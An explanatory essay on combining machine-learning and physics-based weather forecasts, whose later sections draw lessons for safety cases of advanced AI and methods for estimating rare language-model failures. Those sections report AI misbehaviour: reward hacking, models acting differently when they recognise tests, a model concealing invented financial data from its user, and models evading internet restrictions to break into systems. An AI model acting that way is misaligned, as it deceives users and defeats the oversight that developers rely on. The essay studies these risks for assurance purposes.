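NOAA's HGEFS combines 31 physics-based and 31 machine-learning forecasts into one ensemble of 62. In NOAA's initial tests, it did better than either half on most major measures. If one half misses an event, the blend can still warn of it, but with a lower probability than the half that forecast it correctly. For example, if five of the physics-based members forecast record heat and no machine-learning member does, the physics-based ensemble gives a 16% chance and the blend gives 8%. A town that prepares whenever the chance exceeds 10% would act on the physics-based forecast but not on the blend.

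The Canadian and British weather services and ECMWF are testing a different combination, called spectral nudging. As the physics-based model runs, they keep pulling its largest patterns, those longer than 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres, towards a machine-learning forecast, while the physics-based model calculates the smaller features. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that this restores much of the detail that the machine-learning models lose. For temperature about 5.5 kilometres up, the errors of the Canadian and British hybrids were close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model.

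Nudging could help forecast a violent storm when the network forecasts the surrounding weather pattern well. If the network puts the pattern in the wrong place, the physics-based model will too. The Canadian hybrid also inherited its network's tendency to become too cold as the forecast went on.

### Statistical correction

Weather services usually apply a statistical correction before publishing a forecast. This can correct for extremes that the model regularly underestimates, but it can't add a storm that the model failed to produce. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), meteorologists have developed many correction methods over the past few decades.

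Services have to fit the correction to past forecasts by the same model, so after an upgrade they must run the new version on old dates. This takes little computing for a neural network, but many of those dates are in its training data, where its errors are unusually small. A correction based on them would be too weak. Services can avoid this by using only dates after the training period, but those dates include few extremes.

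### Forecasters and public verification

Renate Hagedorn, vice-president of DWD, said at the launch of AICON that human advice remains decisive in critical situations, and that AI would automate standard products without replacing meteorologists' expertise (DWD press release, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026). Forecasters can compare a model with the latest satellite images, and they know how it tends to behave. In 2025, the hurricane centre's forecasters predicted peak winds in the eastern Pacific more accurately than Google's model did, which suggests that their judgment still improves forecasts.

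Forecasters can reject a false alarm more easily than they can notice a miss. The coastal rain in AICON's maps looks wrong, but when every model forecasts a heatwave two degrees too cool, the forecast looks like an ordinary hot day.

Investigating why a forecast missed an event may also be harder. DWD dropped exact reproducibility for AICON because it would have taken too much computing, although physics-based models normally have it. Two runs from the same starting conditions can therefore differ, though probably only slightly, and an investigator cannot exactly recreate the forecast that people relied on.

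Public verification lets outsiders check a service's claims. The US weather service opened verification pages for its three new models in June 2026 (National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026)). Less than six weeks later, it replaced one of them, AIGFS, with a new version meant to improve forecasts of cyclone intensity and rain and to reduce blurring (National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026)). Scores for the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

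It is also unclear how good the first version was. In its announcement, NOAA described that version's cyclone intensity forecasts as worse than the GFS's, but in its *Change Log* it describes them as comparable. NOAA attributes the comparable performance to a new loss function, but its July notice lists such a change as new in version 1.1, so the log may partly describe the later model.

Routine scores can also hide failures on extremes, because they are averages. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues treat good average scores as necessary but not sufficient. They score forecasts against analyses from five centres, so that no model ranks first just by matching its own analysis. They also plan tests on extreme events, but their project's main archive has only 122 start dates, all in 2024, and no ensembles.

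### What the models still need from physics-based systems

ECMWF makes the starting maps for both the AIFS and the IFS with its physics-based model and measurements that include around 60 million satellite observations. Most machine-learning models also learn from data that physics-based models produced, so *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) describes them as an indirect blend of data science and physics.

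This dependence caused a problem when ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026. In tests, the existing AIFS ensemble did worse when it started from the upgraded system's maps. ECMWF therefore trained a new version on data from the upgraded IFS and introduced it on the same day as the upgrade. Users could examine test forecasts starting four weeks before the change. Anyone outside ECMWF who runs an older network from ECMWF's maps could have the same problem and no new version to switch to.

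A service could, in principle, stop running ten-day physics-based forecasts and still make its starting maps, which need physics-based forecasts only a few hours long. That would save a lot of computing, but it would remove the independent forecast for the days when people prepare for an extreme event. If the service ended all physics-based modelling, it could no longer make starting maps the way it does now.

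Cutting research on physics-based models would do damage more slowly. Cyclones in ERA5 are far too weak, so neural networks need better reconstructions of past weather to train on, and those have come from better physics-based models.

No service in the table has announced such a cut. DWD has funding for a new supercomputer, on which it plans to train global and high-resolution regional AI models from 2027 and to run physics-based models with much greater accuracy. But ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet in May 2026, so it no longer gives users those four machine-learning forecasts to compare with the AIFS.

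### Forecasting directly from observations

Some researchers want to remove the physics-based step. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, a regional system from Microsoft that learns only from observations. One network turns scattered station measurements into a complete map, and another steps that map forward in time. Its developers report that it is competitive with operational physics-based forecasts at high resolution, while earlier systems of this type were significantly worse.

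A model of this kind could be a more useful second opinion than another network trained on ERA5, because it would not inherit ERA5's errors. Station records also include local peaks that a grid average smooths out. But training on observations does not add extreme events to the historical record, and the network would have little to learn from in areas with few stations. If services relied on such models alone, they would also have no physics-based starting map to compare with the network's own.

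### How much should services rely on each kind?

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues argue that today's machine-learning models cannot directly replace physics-based ones, because they produce only some of the forecast fields that services need and make systematic errors in high-impact weather, such as forecasting cyclones that are too weak. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend running both kinds of model in parallel for high-risk uses. However, the comparison project and the April study included only single-valued forecasts, so their evidence is strongest for deterministic models.

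The ensemble results support a larger role for machine learning in heatwaves. In 2022, far more heat records exceeded every member of the physics-based IFS ensemble than exceeded every member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble. A service that always treats the raw physics-based forecast as the cautious choice in a heatwave would probably miss more records. The evidence for machine learning is much weaker for the strongest winds and heavy rain, so services have good reason to give the physics-based forecast more weight in those cases.

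The best-documented cases of one kind of model making up for the other's errors come from tests run after the event. GenCast, which did not exist in July 2022, gave a better forecast of London's record heat that month than the IFS ensemble. In the test on the 2023 floods in northern China, Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast let a regional physics-based model give useful rain forecasts days earlier than the American GFS did.

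Google DeepMind says its model helped the hurricane centre forecast Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening, and Chinese officials say their AI models provided key support during extreme rainstorms. Both sources have a stake in the models, and neither shows what the forecasters would have done without them.

Services that run both kinds of model could collect better evidence by recording every case where only one of them forecasts an extreme, whether or not the extreme occurs. If the two were equally likely to be right, either would rarely be right in 21 or more of 30 independent disagreements. Services would need separate counts for heat, wind and rain. These counts would treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a service would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed disaster.

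## What does the weather case imply for the safety assurance of superhuman systems?

Safety assurance means arguing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write this up as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument. The claim needs to be specific enough to test, such as "A city can base its heat warnings on WeatherNext 2 three days ahead", because a claim like "WeatherNext 2 is safe" is too vague to support or refute.

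Machine-learning weather models are superhuman in the narrow sense that, on average, they forecast better than people and the established method. Biegert and colleagues draw no parallel between their results and AI safety, so applying the lessons to general AI systems, such as chatbots and agents that write and run code, is an inference. Its strength depends on how closely those systems resemble weather models.

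### Does a better average show reliability?

A system that beats the best alternative on average may still make larger errors than that alternative in rare, dangerous cases, because those cases barely affect the average. A developer who concludes from the average that people can rely on the system is assuming that smaller errors in ordinary cases mean smaller errors in rare ones.

In the weather tests, a model's average accuracy was often a poor guide to its accuracy in extreme events. GraphCast beat HRES on most averages but missed far more heat records in 2022. Two of the ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested were worse than the IFS ensemble on wind in general but better on wind records. The clearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who removed strong cyclones from the training data and found that average accuracy held up but forecasts of the strongest storms became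 much worse.

Average skill is still some evidence of skill in extreme events. WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble by about the same margin on record heat as on ordinary temperatures, so a developer could argue that general skill usually carries over. But this argument is weakest for events unlike the training data, which are the events a safety case most needs to cover.

Outperforming the alternative on rare events would not be enough to show that a superhuman system is safe. WeatherNext 2 missed far fewer heat records than the IFS ensemble in 2022, but it still missed up to 17% of them completely. A hospital that could not tolerate missing one record in ten would need another safeguard whichever forecast it used. Showing that one forecast is better than another is still very useful to a weather service, because it has to issue some forecast and the better one is usually the safer choice,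 but with a new AI system, the alternative may be not to run it at all.

Wider use can also outweigh a lower error rate. If a human expert makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 10,000 and an AI system in one out of 100,000, using the system for 100 times as many decisions will lead to ten times as many serious mistakes.

### Why the test must be fixed in advance

Biegert and colleagues list seven choices researchers make when they compare weather models: the forecast systems, the observation data, the grid spacing, the weather variables, the region and period, the evaluation method and the definition of an extreme. With only two options for each, there are 128 possible tests. Changing either the score or the reference data reversed the ranking on heat records, so a developer who chose the test after seeing the results could probably find one that favored its model.

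Research on language models, the networks that generate text in chatbots, has found the same dependence on the score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a given word, or part of a word, when fed random inputs. The true rates, measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. An existing method tended to overestimate them. The paper's own method had less bias, but its errors varied more from word to word, and some of its estimates were far too low.

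To score the estimates, they used a family of proper scores. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q) · t^(−α) dt, taken from q to p,

leaving out a small correction that keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α determines whether underestimates or overestimates cost more. The table compares an estimate ten times too high with one ten times too low.

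| Setting | Which error costs more |
|---|---|
| α = 0 (squared error) | The overestimate, by a factor of 100 |
| α = 1.5 | Neither |
| α = 2 | The underestimate, by a factor of 4.8 |

Under the even-handed setting, Parulekar and Liu's method had the lower penalty on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, the method that overestimates did better. Every score in the family is proper, meaning it rewards an honest estimate, so using a proper score doesn't determine which method is best. That depends on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit of catastrophic risks may be better served by a method that overestimates, while a user who suffers from false alarms may prefer the less biased one. Squared error, the most familiar score, would be the worst choice for the audit.

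Fixing the test in advance prevents selective reporting, but it doesn't make the test a good one. Squared error on record days alone would reward exaggeration even if it had been chosen in advance. A stricter requirement is that the verdict hold under every reasonable choice of test. HRES came closest to meeting it on wind, where it had smaller errors than the machine-learning models on the records that occurred, whichever reference data Van Velthoven and colleagues used. But when they kept only cases where HRES and a machine-learning model had both forecast a wind record, the machine-learning models did better against ERA5.

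Developers may also tune their systems to a published test. To guard against this, Parulekar and Liu developed their method on four kinds of input and finalized it before testing it on four others. A safety case would be stronger still if someone other than the developer held the test inputs.

### The optimistic reading

The weather case is also somewhat encouraging. GraphCast and similar models underestimated extremes partly because of what their developers trained them to output. Researchers could measure this underestimation, and for heat it shrank when developers trained ensembles instead.

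The evidence on the training target is strong. Biegert and colleagues traced most of the difference between the scores of HRES and the machine-learning models on record-breaking events to miscalibration rather than missing information. Researchers could measure this fault once they scored those events separately.

It is less certain that the change to ensembles caused the improvement. The models that Van Velthoven and colleagues compared also differ in training period, starting maps and design, so, as they point out, their test does not isolate the effect of training on probabilities. They also suspect that part of the lead on heat comes from the old records. These were taken from ERA5, so a machine-learning model trained on ERA5 shares the climate that defines them, and the IFS ensemble may score worse only because its climate is slightly different. The improvement was also smaller for wind,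 and no ensemble has been tested in a way similar to Sun and colleagues' deletion of strong cyclones.

Some failures of general AI systems also come from the training target. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for completing tasks, and it may find an unintended way to collect the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends cleaning up training tasks and adjusting the automated graders to penalize such hacks. Like replacing squared error with the CRPS, these changes remove a fault by no longer rewarding it.

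But the weather developers had an exact target to switch to, a score on which the honest forecast is provably the best one. Developers of general AI systems have no score with a comparable guarantee for good conduct. Training on a measure can also make it less reliable. WeatherNext 2 became better calibrated by training on the same kind of score that researchers use to test it, but OpenAI wants to stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, because the model might learn to evade the people and programs that monitor that reasoning.

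### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the differences between weather models and general AI systems make the weather models easier to assure. If it is hard to show that weather models are reliable in rare events, it should usually be harder to show this for a system that acts in the world.

A heatwave develops in the same way whether or not anyone is testing the forecast, but an AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI therefore wants developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds beyond which they stop. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the rule of three implies that it probably fails fewer than 1 time in 1,000. But if it recognized 2,700 of them as tests and would otherwise have behaved differently, only the other 300 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 1 in 100. People also react to an AI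 system's responses, so an attacker whose request fails can try another one.

A weather forecast can be checked within days, but an AI system's failure may take much longer to discover, particularly if the system hides it. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A user who didn't notice would count that task as a success, so the recorded failure rate would be too low.

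Weather services can also check a machine-learning forecast against a physics-based model, which works differently. That model can help even if it is worse on average, as HRES did by predicting heat records that GraphCast missed. For a general AI system, the nearest equivalents are other AI models, which may share its faults, and human reviewers, who may not be able to follow its work where it is superhuman.

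InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders think even a system whose behaviour fully matches human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Weather models have not become harder to check as they have improved, because their forecasts can be compared with thermometer readings just as easily as before.

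A forecast causes harm only through what people do with it, so a forecaster can intervene before an error causes damage. An AI agent can do damage directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during security tests and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The ability to act directly makes agents more dangerous, but it also means developers can confine them or block their actions, a defence that weather services lack. A safety case for an agent can therefore rest partly on evidence that the confinement works.

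A weather service can also define in advance the failures it wants to avoid, such as a missed heat record. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks whose failures included some that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Good results on the new tests would show that the known faults had become rarer, but would provide little evidence about failures that no one has foreseen.

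Unforeseen weather is a milder problem than unforeseen behavior by an AI agent. If a weather model mishandles an unprecedented combination of wind and humidity, the failure still appears as an error in wind, rain or temperature, and a score that covers every day includes it. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for everything an AI agent might do.

General AI systems are much easier to test than weather models because the atmosphere runs only once, while a developer can give a language model the same request a million times, or a million different requests, and collect the answers in days.

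### Estimating rare failures of language models

Even so, repeated testing is too slow for the rarest failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. They estimate the risk at deployment from a much smaller test. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they tested.

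They start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails in 100 tries might still succeed once in 1,000, and at deployment much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The team transforms each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). For the highest scores, extreme-value statistics suggests that

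log(1/n) = a·ψ + b,

where ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the top query in 1,000 has 1%. The line then gives 4.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 13% for the top query in 100,000. If the top query in 1,000 had 0.5% instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be 4.4%. A small change in the test set can change the forecast about threefold, and Jones and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation.

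The forecasts were tested on 100,000 generated queries that asked for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only those with the highest probabilities.

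The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The team used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a telltale keyword within that sentence, and the share of sampled answers that contained the keyword anywhere. The keyword within the sentence is more probable than the whole sentence, but using its probability means assuming that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

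A larger limitation is that the test queries came from the same source as the simulated deployment queries, whereas real attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses. The forecasts also covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could be extended to billions of queries, because this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They may be right if the same kinds of query cause the failures at every scale, but the pattern can change, as it did with Sun and colleagues' cyclones.

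Other researchers use importance sampling to estimate how often one fixed request leads to a failure. They alter the model so that it fails more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are failures, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Each failure then counts as one-thousandth of a failure, so the original model's failure rate is about 1 in 50,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating harmful-answer rates of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including any failures.

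Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated rates as low as 1 in a billion by training the altered model's weights to make the failure more likely, while limiting how far it drifts from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true rates they could establish independently. For the rarest events, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the training of the altered model.

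An estimate from 128 samples of the smaller of the two models was typically within a factor of 16 of the true failure rate in 95% of repeated runs. If the true rate is 1 in a billion and the system runs a billion times a day, it fails about once a day, but the estimate could fall anywhere from one failure every 16 days to 16 a day. That is far more precise than any estimate available for the rarest weather, but it may still be too rough to decide whether the risk of a catastrophic failure is acceptable.

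These methods share a weakness with the rare-event sampling of simulated heatwaves. If the altered model never produces some kind of failure that the original can produce, the estimate will be too low, and the sample may not show it. Yang and colleagues also have to specify the failure beforehand, and their estimate applies to one request at a time. Their larger model has about 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and Parulekar and Liu's models have only one to four layers. Nobody has yet shown that the methods work on the long chains of actions agents take.

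### Safety cases for general AI systems

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

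The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave and how they contain and monitor it, but not how the finished model is used, inside the company or outside it. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

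Most of these rules concern what the developer does. Like the trial periods and forecasters that weather services use, they can catch faults that no test had anticipated. But measuring how often a system fails requires a definition of failure and a count of the cases in which it could have occurred. OpenAI's six incident reports of September 2026 provide neither, and the company said that they don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. A list of missed heatwaves has the same limitation if it omits the number that the model forecast correctly.

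OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. During training it uses isolated computing environments and monitoring, and during deployment it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. If four layers each missed one dangerous action in ten, and their misses were independent, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But if one dangerous action in 100 were of a kind that all four missed, the combined miss rate would be at least one in 100. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tended to make errors on the same records, and a safety case would need similar evidence on whether its layers fail together.

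A later OpenAI proposal shows how hard it is to agree on a measure. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI favours basing these limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests.

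Perplexity is an average, which may be acceptable for measuring general capability. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed a limit, much as ERA5 and the HRES analysis differ on which heat records were broken.

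A developer could make a narrower claim that is easier to check, for example that an agent deletes files it was not asked to delete in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks of a certain kind. The developer would have to decide beforehand what counts as such a deletion, who judges it and which tasks are representative, and the agent must not be able to tell the tests from real work. By the rule of three, the claim then needs about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure. Collecting that many cases is feasible for software, though not for heatwaves, and importance sampling might reduce the number. The claim would not cover harms that the developer had not thought to define. The safety case for those harms would have to rest on limits to what the agent can reach, such as OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models without live internet access.
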